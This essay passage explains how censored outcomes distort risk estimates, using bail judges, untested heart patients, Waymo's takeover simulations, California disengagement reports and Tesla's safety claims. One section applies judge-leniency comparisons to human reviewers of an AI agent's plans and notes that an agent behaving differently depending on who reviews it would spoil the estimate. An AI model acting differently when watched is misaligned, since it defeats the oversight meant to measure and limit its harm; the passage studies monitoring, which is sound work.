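The lenient judge must also have released everyone the rule being tested would release. Contraction always meets this condition because it only removes people from the group the lenient judge released. But this means it tests the model together with the lenient judge, who had already jailed ten people. Suppose the model alone would have released four of those ten and instead jailed four more of the other 90, including one who missed a date. It would then have eight known missed dates and four unknown outcomes, so its total would be between 8 and 12, at worst a tie with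 the strict judge.

Finally, the lenient judge must not be unusually good at spotting hidden danger. If the judge chose those ten people well by using information absent from the record, the model would get credit for the judge's skill. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by training a model only on people released by the most lenient judges and applying it to people released by stricter ones. If the lenient judges had been better at spotting hidden danger, the people they released would have been safer than their records suggested, and the model would have predicted too little risk for the others, but its predictions were about right.

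### What the New York judges could have done

The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth jailed 6.6 more of every 100 defendants, and their defendants missed 9.9% fewer court dates. If the additional defendants had been chosen by predicted risk, jailing the same number would have cut missed court dates by 20.1%, and jailing only 2.8 more per 100 would have matched the judges' 9.9% reduction. Only about a third of the additional defendants the judges jailed were among the riskiest 12%, although that group was large enough to supply all of them.

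A more ambitious policy would let the model choose everyone to release. To simulate it, Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate jailed defendants' outcomes from those of similar people whom judges had released. In the simulation, the policy led to 24.7% fewer missed court dates at the same release rate, or 42.0% fewer people in jail with the same number of missed court dates. The researchers point out that this method could underestimate risk. If judges jail every young defendant with a gang tattoo and the data don't mention tattoos, the simulation will assign them the low risk of young defendants without one.

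They therefore also tested the worst case, in which everyone whom the most lenient judges jailed would have missed a court date. The estimated reduction in missed dates was then about 14%, which is 58.3% of the original estimate, and the reduction in jailing was about 19%. Some gain remains because most of it comes from jailing risky people whom judges had released, and their outcomes are known. All these figures assume that judges would follow the model.

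Later studies support the finding that judges make avoidable mistakes, though they measure different things. Courthouse News reported in *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* that Ashesh Rambachan estimates at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic errors in predicting misconduct. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendation.

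If a model with a fixed threshold replaced the judges, this kind of comparison would no longer be possible, because nobody more lenient would release the people the model rejected. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes such a system, which accepts everyone whose score reaches the threshold and collects outcomes only for them. Each new version is therefore trained on people its predecessor accepted.

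### Cases that every expert rejects

Contraction can't recover the outcomes of people whom no judge releases. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. Weighting can't recover these outcomes either, because it requires every kind of defendant to have some chance of release (positivity).

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose using experts' agreement in place of missing outcomes. They first train a model to predict the experts' decisions, which are on record for every case. If the predicted chance of an expert letting a case through is below 5%, they add the case to the training data with the outcome the experts seem to expect. They can then apply the usual inverse-probability weights to the remaining cases, if nothing unrecorded affects both the decision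 and the outcome.

They tested this on data from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first report about each of 47,305 children. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and only investigated reports have data on whether the child went into care within two years. Adding the experts' labels hardly changed overall accuracy, probably because few reports were almost certain to be dismissed. The labels mattered much more with partly artificial data, where a model trained only on investigated reports did badly on the confidently dismissed ones. Testing on investigated reports alone didn't reveal this problem. However, the researchers had constructed those data so that the confident dismissals were correct, so the test shows how much the method helps when experts who agree are right, but not whether they are right in practice.

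Measuring agreement is also hard because usually only one expert sees each case. If one call worker handles all the night calls and dismisses a certain kind, a model will confidently predict those dismissals even though nobody else has judged such a call. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) therefore estimates how much each expert's past decisions influence a prediction. It counts experts as consistent only if the prediction is confident and rests on several experts' decisions.

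This can't exclude a mistake the experts share, and De-Arteaga and colleagues say that the observed data can't validate the assumption. It may not hold for bail, because judges who never release murder suspects may be obeying the law rather than predicting a missed court date. Filling in "would not have appeared" would then be wrong for many of those suspects. The New York judges also mostly agreed on which recorded characteristics made a defendant risky, yet the model ranked defendants better than they did.

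### What disagreement can identify

When judges disagree about whom to release, comparing their results can help estimate the risk of the defendants they disagree about, which isn't possible when they agree. In the contraction example, the lenient judge released 20 more people than the strict one and had six more missed court dates. If the lenient judge would have released everyone the strict judge did, the 20 additional people had a risk of 6/20, or 30%.

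Economists call the judge assignment an *instrument*, something that affects the outcome only by changing the decision. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a guide to the method, explains that the decisions that differ between judges are mostly close calls. The 30% therefore describes borderline defendants. If a judge also phoned defendants before their court date, the assignment would no longer be a valid instrument, because the calls would also lead more of them to appear.

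The assumption that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge releases is also demanding. It holds if the two judges have equal skill and different thresholds, but a strict judge who reads people badly may release some whom the lenient judge would jail. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) discusses an argument that the usual form of the assumption implies that all judges are equally skilled, and offers a weaker version that allows skill to differ between groups of judges.

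Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, ask when such differences reveal the average risk of everyone with a given record x. If Z stands for the judge, their formula is

P(Y = 1 | x) = Cov(DY, Z | x) / Cov(D, Z | x),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. With two judges, this is the same calculation as before, (18 − 12)/(90 − 70) = 30%. It gives the average risk only if the judge's influence on a defendant's chance of release is unrelated to the defendant's risk. In the example, that can't be true. Even if all ten people jailed by the lenient judge would have missed a date, the total would be 28 of 100. The formula gives too high a figure because the judges disagree about people who are riskier than average.

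Chen and colleagues consider this condition too strong for many real cases and derive bounds that don't need it. For each judge, the limits are the first section's bounds, here the missed dates alone and the missed dates plus the jailings. Since all judges see similar defendants, the analyst can keep the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit:

| Judge | Released | Missed a date | Limits on the risk |
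|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70 of 100 | 12 | 12% to 42% |
| Lenient | 90 of 100 | 18 | 18% to 28% |
| Careless | 60 of 100 | 20 | 20% to 60% |
| All three | | | 20% to 28% |

The careless judge releases the fewest people, but the 20 missed court dates among them still narrow the range, because they show that at least two of the ten people the lenient judge jailed needed to be jailed.

Chen and colleagues then train a classifier to do as well as possible in the worst case. If the risk for some record is between 40% and 70%, it predicts a missed date, because the range extends further above 50% than below. They tested this on 10,459 home loans with known repayment. Ten simulated loan officers decided which outcomes were available for training, partly based on a hidden factor related to repayment. Weighting by the recorded information did about as well as no correction. The classifier based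 on bounds did better, and its advantage grew as the hidden factor's influence increased. When the exact formula's condition held, it still beat the classifier based on that formula, perhaps because the ratio is hard to estimate. But the simulated officers received loans at random, and real loan officers may specialise.

Some questions require only the average risk across all defendants. If one judge released nearly everyone, an analyst could measure it directly from that judge's cases. Otherwise, the analyst can extend the trend across judges. Going from 70 to 90 releases adds six missed court dates, so a straight line gives 21 for 100 releases. That is probably too low, because the last ten people are those even the lenient judge wouldn't release. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull use the near-random assignment of New York judges to estimate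 average risk by race. They conclude that two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants comes from unequal treatment of people with the same risk.

### Heart patients whom doctors didn't test

Doctors often learn whether a patient has a disease only if they order a definitive test. Judging a diagnostic method only on tested patients can therefore misstate its accuracy, an error called *verification bias*. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows that this selective testing can both exaggerate a model's accuracy and teach the model to rank patients in the wrong order.

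They studied models that look for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, in an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Confirming the disease requires catheterisation, in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart's arteries. Some forms of the disease leave the ECG normal, so doctors test a patient with a normal ECG only if something else worries them, such as severe symptoms. A hypothetical example shows the effect:

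| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill | 100 (10%) | 300 (30%) |
| Tested | 125 | 900 |
| Ill among the tested | 80 (64%) | 270 (30%) |
| Ill among the untested | 20 (2.3%) | 30 (30%) |

A model trained on the tested patients correctly learns that a normal ECG goes with a higher rate of disease in that group, but among the untested patients it is supposed to help, a normal ECG goes with a lower rate.

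At a US hospital, Schubert and colleagues trained three models on catheterised patients to predict who would need a stent or bypass surgery. Their AUCs among such patients were 0.740 to 0.770. For 65,854 emergency visits with neither a definitive test nor a stress test, the researchers used death and other serious heart events within 30 days in place of the missing diagnosis. The AUCs were 0.381 to 0.478, worse than guessing. The two sets of AUCs are for different outcomes, and a patient can die for reasons other than a missed heart problem, so the drop alone doesn't prove the explanation.

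A comparison with a single outcome is more convincing. The researchers used data from a hospital in Chongqing, China, to train separate models for different forms of the disease, then applied them to the same untested US patients. The models for three types of heart attack had AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709. The model for unstable angina, which often leaves no trace on an ECG, had an AUC of 0.310. Of the tenth of patients it rated safest, 34.3% had a serious event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it rated riskiest.

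In simulations by Schubert and colleagues, the order reversed only when testing was selective and some cases were invisible on the ECG. Weighting patients by their chance of being tested given the ECG didn't fix this, but weighting by their true chance, which included information the doctors had and the model lacked, did. They recommend training on forms of disease that the ECG can show and evaluating models on untested patients wherever possible.

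### Strict and lenient reviewers of an AI agent

A company whose employees review an AI agent's plans could copy the courts by assigning tasks to reviewers at random. The overseer in the first section stopped 400 of 10,000 tasks and let 40 harmful ones through. From that log alone, the agent's unsupervised harm rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 4.4%. If a more lenient reviewer received another 10,000 tasks of the same kind, stopped 150 and let 100 harmful ones through, the range would narrow to between 1.0% and 2.5%, which includes the true rate of 2%.

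The comparison also shows how many of the strict reviewer's additional stops were needed, which can't be calculated from that reviewer's log alone. The strict reviewer made 250 more stops and had 60 fewer harms. If the strict reviewer would have stopped everything the lenient one did, about one in four of the additional stops was needed.

Contraction can also test an automated gate before anyone relies on it. The company takes the 9,850 tasks that the lenient reviewer let through, removes the 250 that a classifier rates riskiest, and counts the harms among the other 9,600. If it counts 30 harms, the lenient reviewer and the classifier together let through fewer harms than the strict reviewer, with the same number of stops.

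Tasks must actually be assigned to reviewers at random. If managers send worrying tasks to their most careful reviewer, the two logs will cover different kinds of work. Reviewers must also affect the outcome only by stopping or allowing a task. A reviewer who also suggests a safer plan spoils the comparison, and so does an agent that behaves differently when it knows who is reviewing it. When there are many reviewers with few tasks each, someone can look lenient by chance, and *Leniency Designs* recommends estimation methods made for this problem.

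Getting this evidence meant allowing more harm, since the lenient reviewer let through 60 more harmful tasks than the strict one. The evidence is also incomplete, because neither log records what would have happened in tasks that both reviewers would stop, such as a command to delete a customer database.

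## Waymo's simulations of what would have happened without the driver

*Counterfactual simulation* replays a recorded situation in a simulator to estimate what would have happened if a person hadn't intervened. A company can do this by rerunning its own software from the moment the person took over, whereas a court can't find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to test drives by Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project.

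The drives took place around Phoenix, Arizona, on roads with speed limits up to 45 mph. In 2019, Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles there with a trained operator in the driver's seat, ready to take over. Between January 2019 and September 2020, they drove another 65,000 miles with nobody in the driver's seat.

### From a takeover to a simulated contact

The replay of a takeover works like this:

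1. The simulator starts with the car's recorded position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. It runs Waymo's driving software forward for a few seconds, using the recorded sensor data.
2. It checks whether the simulated car ever overlaps with another road user. At this stage, everyone else moves exactly as in the recording.
3. If there is an overlap, a model of human behaviour replaces the other person's recorded movement. The modelled person brakes or swerves after a reaction time.
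4. If the two still touch, Waymo counts a simulated contact and estimates its severity from the speed, the angle and the kind of road user.

The third step is needed because other people reacted to what the operator did. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the replay, the simulated car keeps slowing and the recorded car behind drives straight through it, although a real driver would probably have braked.

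The researchers ran the replays with the software version that was on the car at the time. Engineers had used the 2019 takeovers to improve later versions, so replaying them with the newest software could have made the results look too good.

Simulation generates the part of a drive that the driver's intervention cut off. Unlike weighting, it doesn't need similar drives that nobody interrupted (the positivity requirement), but the simulator has to be accurate.

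### 20 contacts or 47

Waymo's cars physically touched another vehicle or person 20 times. In 27 other cases, the operator took over and the simulation ended in a contact, for a total of 47. Two of the 20 real contacts happened after a takeover and would have been worse without it, according to the simulation. Schwall and colleagues count these two as simulated contacts, so they report 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

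| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated | Severe enough for an airbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Angled, mostly at junctions | 1 | 14 | 5 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Other vehicle reversing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hitting the car | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 29 | 8 |

Counting only actual contacts would reduce the total by 57%, from about 7.7 to 3.3 per million miles. It would also give a misleading picture of how these cars crash. Most of the actual contacts were rear-end collisions, and in nearly all of those another vehicle hit the Waymo. An operator can brake for a car that pulls out at a junction, but can do little about one that hits the stopped Waymo from behind. In four simulated contacts, a driver tried to pass on the right while the Waymo was slowing for a right turn. The operator took over each time,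 so this kind of collision doesn't appear among the actual contacts.

Of the 47 contacts, 30 were in the lowest severity class, with no injury expected. The other 17 were in the next class, which starts at a 10% chance of at least a minor injury, including eight severe enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle. None were in the two highest classes, but zero in 6.1 million miles is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5 per million miles. For comparison, Waymo now estimates that human drivers in Phoenix have 0.10 serious-injury crashes per million miles. Schwall and colleagues also say their mileage is too small to draw conclusions about severe crashes.

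### What a safe ending can't show

In 27 cases, the operator took over and the drive ended safely, but Waymo's simulation of the same event without the takeover ended in a contact. An analyst who treated every takeover with a safe ending as needless would count all 27 as operator mistakes. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), a study of Tesla users, one driver explains why a safe ending doesn't show that a takeover was needless: "You don't know if it would have turned itself because you intervened."

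The simulation indicates that the operator made the two real contacts that followed a takeover less severe, although the contacts alone might suggest that the operator failed.

A replay that ends without contact doesn't prove that the takeover was unreasonable. If a situation has a one-in-100 chance of a serious crash, 99 of 100 replays may end safely, but the operator is still right to take over every time.

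### Reaction times and other assumptions

More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. The rest led to 27 contacts, so there must have been more than 27,000 takeovers. The bounds from the first section would be useless here because they would put the true number of contacts anywhere from 20 to more than 27,000. The simulation narrows this range to a single number, which depends heavily on the simulation's assumptions.

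One assumption is how quickly other people react. Suppose two cars are driving at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, with a gap of 20 metres. The front car brakes to a stop, and the car behind brakes equally hard after a reaction time of t seconds. They touch if

13.4 × t > 20,

which means if the driver behind takes longer than about 1.5 seconds. If one in ten drivers is that slow, 100 such takeovers would have led to about ten contacts. A model in which everyone reacts after 1.2 seconds gives none, and one in which everyone reacts after 1.6 seconds gives 100.

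Waymo's models have the weakness of producing only one response to each situation. Schwall and colleagues chose this design for transparency and simplicity, and suggest probabilistic responses as a possible improvement. The models draw on data from real collisions and near-collisions, but they are proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check them.

Some cases also depend on a judgement about how the other person would react. In the simulated head-on collision, a driver was coming the wrong way down the Waymo's lane late at night. The simulated Waymo stopped, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. The researchers assumed that this driver was impaired or exhausted and wouldn't react. If the driver had swerved, the cars might not have collided.

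Waymo analyses every takeover, but models other people's reactions only if the first replay shows an overlap. The models can therefore remove a contact but never add one to a takeover that looked harmless. Someone who stayed clear in the recording might have reacted badly to the car's own manoeuvre, or been distracted at the wrong moment. If one in 1,000 of the apparently harmless takeovers would have led to a contact in this way, the total would rise from 47 to about 74. The total could also be too high, because some of the people in the simulated contacts might have avoided them.

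The simulation covers only a few seconds, which Schwall and colleagues argue makes people's reactions easier to predict. Its short length also keeps the simulated car close to the real one, whose sensors recorded the data after the takeover. If the operator brakes firmly from 40 mph while the simulated car keeps going, the two are about 10 metres apart after two seconds and 40 metres apart after four, so the recording shows less and less of what the simulated car would have seen. But a short simulation can't reveal a mistake that causes trouble a minute later.

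It also leaves out any second collision. In police records for similar roads, a second impact was worse than the first in about 1% of collisions between vehicles, but in 5% of fatal ones.

### Google's estimate of one in five

Earlier simulations by Google and Waymo suggested that about one in five reported manual takeovers would have ended in a collision, according to a report on safety arguments for autonomous systems by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021). In Schwall and colleagues' data, the share is below one in 1,000.

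The two figures differ mostly because they count different takeovers. Waymo (2016) told California's vehicle regulator that its operators took over many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. It replayed the takeovers in a simulator, which could also create thousands of variations with slightly different timings, speeds and angles. But it had to report only technical failures and the takeovers that safe driving required. The one-in-five figure therefore applies to a small group of takeovers that already looked dangerous, while Schwall and colleagues' figure includes the routine ones.

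In the reporting period that ended in November 2015, Google's cars drove 424,331 miles in California, and safe driving required about 68 takeovers. If one in five of these would have ended in a collision, that is about 14 collisions, or 32 per million miles, compared with 4.8 per million miles for the 29 simulated contacts in 2019. The software had probably improved, but the roads, the operators and perhaps the simulator were also different.

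### Millions of miles with nobody at the wheel

With no operator in the car, nobody can take over just before a crash, so this form of censoring largely disappears. Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles in five urban areas up to June 2026. The human crash rates used for comparison come from police records. They cover similar vehicles on surface streets in the same areas and are adjusted for where Waymo drives most.

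| Crashes per million miles | Waymo without a driver | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Airbag in the Waymo or the human's car | 0.05 | 1.06 |

In a peer-reviewed 2025 paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues analyzed the first 56.7 million of these miles. They found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than among human drivers, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

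Both of these comparisons come from Waymo, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation, also found a large difference. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it reported that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco.

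Injury figures probably make driverless cars look somewhat safer than they are, because an empty car has nobody inside to get hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless crashes in federal data involved a car without passengers. Among the more serious crashes from 2021 to 2024, 28% of driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% of crashes with human drivers. The share was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars explain about two-fifths of the gap.

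Airbag crashes allow a rough comparison with the 2019 simulations, because both sources count crashes with an airbag in any vehicle:

| Phoenix area, airbag in any vehicle | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| 2019 data, actual outcomes only | 0.5 |
| 2019 data, actual and simulated outcomes | 1.3 |
| Waymo without a driver, up to June 2026 | 0.30 |
| Human drivers | 1.32 |

The 2019 software seems more than 60% better than human drivers when only actual outcomes are counted, but it is about level with them once the simulated outcomes of the censored events are included. The 1.3 is based on only eight events, so the true rate could easily be half or twice as high, and the human rate comes from other years and partly from other streets.

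The driverless rate of 0.30 is lower than both 2019 figures, but that doesn't show that the simulation overestimated the risk, because Waymo has changed its software since then, partly by using simulated contacts to find and fix problems. Angled collisions made up five of the eight airbag events in 2019, but collisions at intersections made up only 12 of about 79 in the driverless record. Either the engineers fixed much of what the simulation revealed or the simulation overestimated the danger at intersections, and the crash data fit both explanations.

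Another pattern from 2019 does appear again: driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead much less often than they are hit from behind. The Waymo hit the vehicle ahead in only one of the 16 rear-end contacts, and that contact was simulated. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars from all companies hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit. Human drivers hit and are hit equally often.

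Remote staff can still assist driverless cars, so the driverless record may also include some human help. If a car stops and requests guidance, nobody learns what it would have done alone. Jang warns that a remote operator may even be driving the car, and that companies report operators differently on the federal crash form. Waymo lists no operator for its driverless cars, while its former competitor Cruise listed a remote one.

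A proper test of the simulation would compare the same software on the same streets with and without an operator. The driverless cars should have about 7.7 contacts per million miles if the simulation was right, and about 3.3 if the operators' takeovers prevented no contacts. Roughly two million driverless miles would usually be enough to tell these rates apart. Schwall and colleagues had 65,000 driverless miles, with one collision, in which another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

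## Takeover counts and crash rates as measures of self-driving reliability

Few companies publish replays like Waymo's, so outsiders mostly have to judge a self-driving car by how often its safety driver takes over or how often it crashes. Counting every takeover as a failure understates the car's reliability, since some takeovers are needless. Crash counts overstate it because they leave out the accidents the driver prevented.

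### What California counted

For more than a decade, companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report their "disengagements", or takeovers, every year. Only technical failures and takeovers required for safety counted. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* required companies to give the kind of road and the cause for each disengagement, and to say whether the car or the driver had started it. Companies also had to report the miles each car had driven each month.

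News reports quote the average number of miles driven per takeover. In 2019, Waymo averaged 13,219 miles and Cruise 12,221, according to Claims Journal (2020), which also noted that some of the biggest companies doubted the value of the data. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog used the same measure to criticize Nuro, which is working with Uber on a robotaxi service. Nuro's average fell from 2,044 miles per takeover in 2024 to 646 in 2025.

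The drop is too large to be chance, since Nuro reported 244 takeovers in 2025 and would have had about 77 at the previous year's rate. But the average doesn't show whether the cars got worse. Moving to harder streets or telling drivers to step in sooner would have had the same effect. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), which covers more than 9 million test miles, that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

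### The car, the driver and the road in one number

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains why the takeover rate doesn't measure safety. It distinguishes takeovers that the car requests from those that the driver initiates. In Google's first report, which covered 14 months up to November 2015, the car detected a failure 272 times and drivers took over on their own initiative 69 times, according to Automotive Fleet. Four in five takeovers therefore depended on how sensitive the car's fault detection was. A company could have lowered its takeover rate by making the detector less sensitive, without fixing any faults.

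The driver's own takeovers depend on the driver as well as the car. If the car makes e dangerous errors per mile, the driver catches a share c of them and also takes over needlessly f times per mile, then

takeovers per mile = e × c + f.

Someone who wants to remove the driver needs to know e. Suppose a car makes 10 dangerous errors in 100,000 miles:

| | Cautious driver | Relaxed driver |
|---|---|---|
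| Errors caught | 9 | 6 |
| Needless takeovers | 21 | 2 |
| Miles per takeover | 3,333 | 12,500 |
| Errors missed | 1 | 4 |

The car is the same in both columns, but it looks almost four times as reliable with the driver who misses more of its errors. Zhao and colleagues expect drivers to miss a larger share of errors as the software improves, because people who trust a car watch it less closely. Most missed errors end harmlessly by luck and do not appear in the takeover report.

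The choice of roads can have an equally large effect. If a car needs one takeover per 2,000 miles downtown and one per 20,000 in the suburbs, a company that splits its driving evenly between them averages about 3,600 miles per takeover. If it does only a tenth of its driving downtown, it averages about 10,500. Readers of California's reports couldn't correct for this, because companies gave the road type for each takeover but not for the miles they drove.

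Zhao and colleagues also warn that publishing the rate gives companies an incentive to improve the number instead of the car's safety.

### Four companies over two years

The reports did make it possible to study trends. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) analysed every takeover that four companies reported between December 2017 and November 2019.

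| Company | Cars | Miles | Takeovers | Miles per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710,136 | 224 | 12,099 |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,278,661 | 154 | 8,303 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 190,871 | 43 | 4,439 |
| Zoox | 32 | 97,780 | 58 | 1,686 |

Their basic model gives the expected takeovers of car i on day t as

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t),

where xᵢ(t) is how many thousand miles the car drove that day and λ₀(t) is the company's takeover rate per thousand miles at that date. They estimated λ₀ in several ways:

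- *Curves from software testing* assume that the rate follows a formula with two or three unknowns. One of them, the Musa-Okumoto model, is λ₀(t) = θ₂ / (1 + θ₁θ₂t), where θ₂ is the starting rate and θ₁ determines how fast the rate falls. For Zoox, the best estimate of θ₁ was 0, which means a constant rate of 0.59.
- *A spline*, a flexible curve made of joined pieces, lets the data determine the shape and shows whether the formulas fit.
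- *A frailty model* multiplies each car's rate by a random factor to estimate how much cars from one company differ after allowing for mileage. Hong and colleagues found no sign of such differences.

Over the two years, the rate fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 for Waymo and from 0.2 to 0.05 for Cruise. Pony AI's rate fell from 10 to 0.1, but all its takeovers in the first 200 days came from two cars that had driven very little.

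Hong and colleagues interpret the falling rates as more reliable technology, which is plausible, but these models all estimate takeover rates without a term for the driver's caution or the difficulty of the street. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on speed or on whether a car was on a busy street or a freeway. Zoox, which had the highest rate, tested in downtown San Francisco. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025), a review of data for AI reliability research, still lists these takeovers as an example of clearly defined "failures".

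Even a trend in real failures would be weak evidence about the current software. Zhao and colleagues fitted similar models to 51 months of Waymo's takeovers and consider them useful for planning tests. But a rate that falls on average can still rise after a particular update. If Waymo's software needed one takeover per 20,000 miles and an update raised that rate fivefold, the fitted curve would keep predicting improvement until the data included the new takeovers. Safety depends on how the latest version will perform, and there is always the least evidence about that version.

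### The reports since April 2026

California dropped disengagement reports in rules that took effect on April 28, 2026. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the old reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. It describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, even a routine or precautionary one, but the rule's text covered only failures and takeovers required for safety. Companies may therefore not all have counted the same events.

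According to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), monthly reporting began on August 26. A company testing with a driver reports its miles, collisions, hard braking and system failures. A driver's takeover counts as a system failure if it is caused by a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from doing its part of the driving reliably. Companies testing without a driver report stuck cars instead of system failures.

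The narrower definition should remove many needless takeovers from the count, but it may also remove some of the most informative ones. If a driver steps in because the software worked as designed but misjudged a gap in traffic, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned and leave the takeover out.

The definition of hard braking leaves less room for interpretation. The car must slow by at least 3 metres per second while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The same definition applies with and without a driver, so the two kinds of testing are easier to compare. But a driver who steers around the danger, or takes over early and brakes gently, prevents hard braking that would have been counted.

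The rules also require a company to test ordinary cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to offer a commercial service, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must also present a structured argument that the car is safe. This is necessary because 50,000 miles are far too few to show that serious crashes are rare.

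### Ten times safer, with a driver watching

Tesla is missing from California's takeover data. Goytia (2026) reports in *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles* that the company recorded no autonomous test miles in the state for the sixth year in a row. Its Full Self-Driving (FSD) system steers and brakes by itself, but in customers' cars the driver has to watch the road throughout. California's old takeover reports left out systems that depend on the driver this way.

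Tesla instead relies on crash rates, and its executives have repeatedly said that FSD is up to 10 times safer than human drivers. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* reports on a May 2026 Reuters investigation of this claim. For its own cars, Tesla had counted only crashes in which an airbag went off, but it had compared them with all US crashes, including minor ones. It had also compared Teslas with the average US car, which is much older and lacks newer safety features.

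In June, senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, whether it had evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the underlying crash data. They also asked the agency to strengthen its reporting requirements.

Better data would fix the mismatch in the types of crash, but not the effect of supervision. Suppose a car on its own would crash once every 50,000 miles, and an attentive driver prevents 19 of every 20 crashes, so that together they crash once every million miles. If people driving ordinary cars crash once every 500,000 miles, the supervised car is twice as safe as they are, but the car alone is ten times as dangerous. If one crash in five sets off an airbag, comparing the supervised car's airbag crashes with all crashes in ordinary cars makes it look ten times safer instead of twice as safe. The numbers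 are invented, but such a claim could be made about a car that is unsafe without supervision.

Excluding crashes that happen after the driver takes over wouldn't give the self-driving system's own crash rate either, because a system that handed back control one second before every impact would then have no recorded crashes.

When Tesla's robotaxi service started in Austin, Texas, in 2025, an employee rode in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor. A monitor who can stop the car but not steer it probably prevents fewer crashes than a person in the driver's seat would. The crash rate should therefore be closer to what it would be if nobody could intervene, but the crashes alone don't show how much closer.

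### What 380,000 miles can rule out

Miles driven with no one on board to intervene are better evidence, and Tesla has begun to report some. On a July 2026 earnings call, its AI chief said the robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, 2026).

If such incidents happen at a rate of r per mile, the probability of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

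r = ln 20 / n ≈ 3 / 380,000,

or about one incident per 127,000 miles. By the same formula, California's 50,000 test miles without an event would allow one per 17,000.

Human drivers have far fewer than one serious crash per 127,000 miles. In the figures Waymo uses for comparison, they have 1.61 crashes in which an airbag deploys per million miles, or one per 620,000 miles. A robotaxi fleet exactly as safe as those drivers would have a 54% chance of driving 380,000 miles without such a crash. To show at 95% confidence that its airbag crash rate was no higher than theirs, the fleet would need to drive about 1.9 million miles without an airbag crash. Human drivers have 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, and to show the same for those, the fleet would need 14 million miles without one. These figures are only rough guides for Tesla's robotaxis, which drive on different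 streets from the human drivers in Waymo's comparison.

The calculation also assumes that someone defined a "notable" incident, to use Tesla's word, before the driving began. If the company classifies events afterward, it can keep the count at zero by making the definition stricter, and no formula can correct for that. Even on the most generous reading, the limit applies only to notable incidents and allows for any number of minor ones.

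### Assuming the worst that the evidence allows

The same formula makes it very hard to show that a car rarely kills anyone. Human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, according to the US Department of Transportation. A self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. But a company usually has some evidence about its car's safety before the road test, for example from checking a simple backup system that can stop the car safely.

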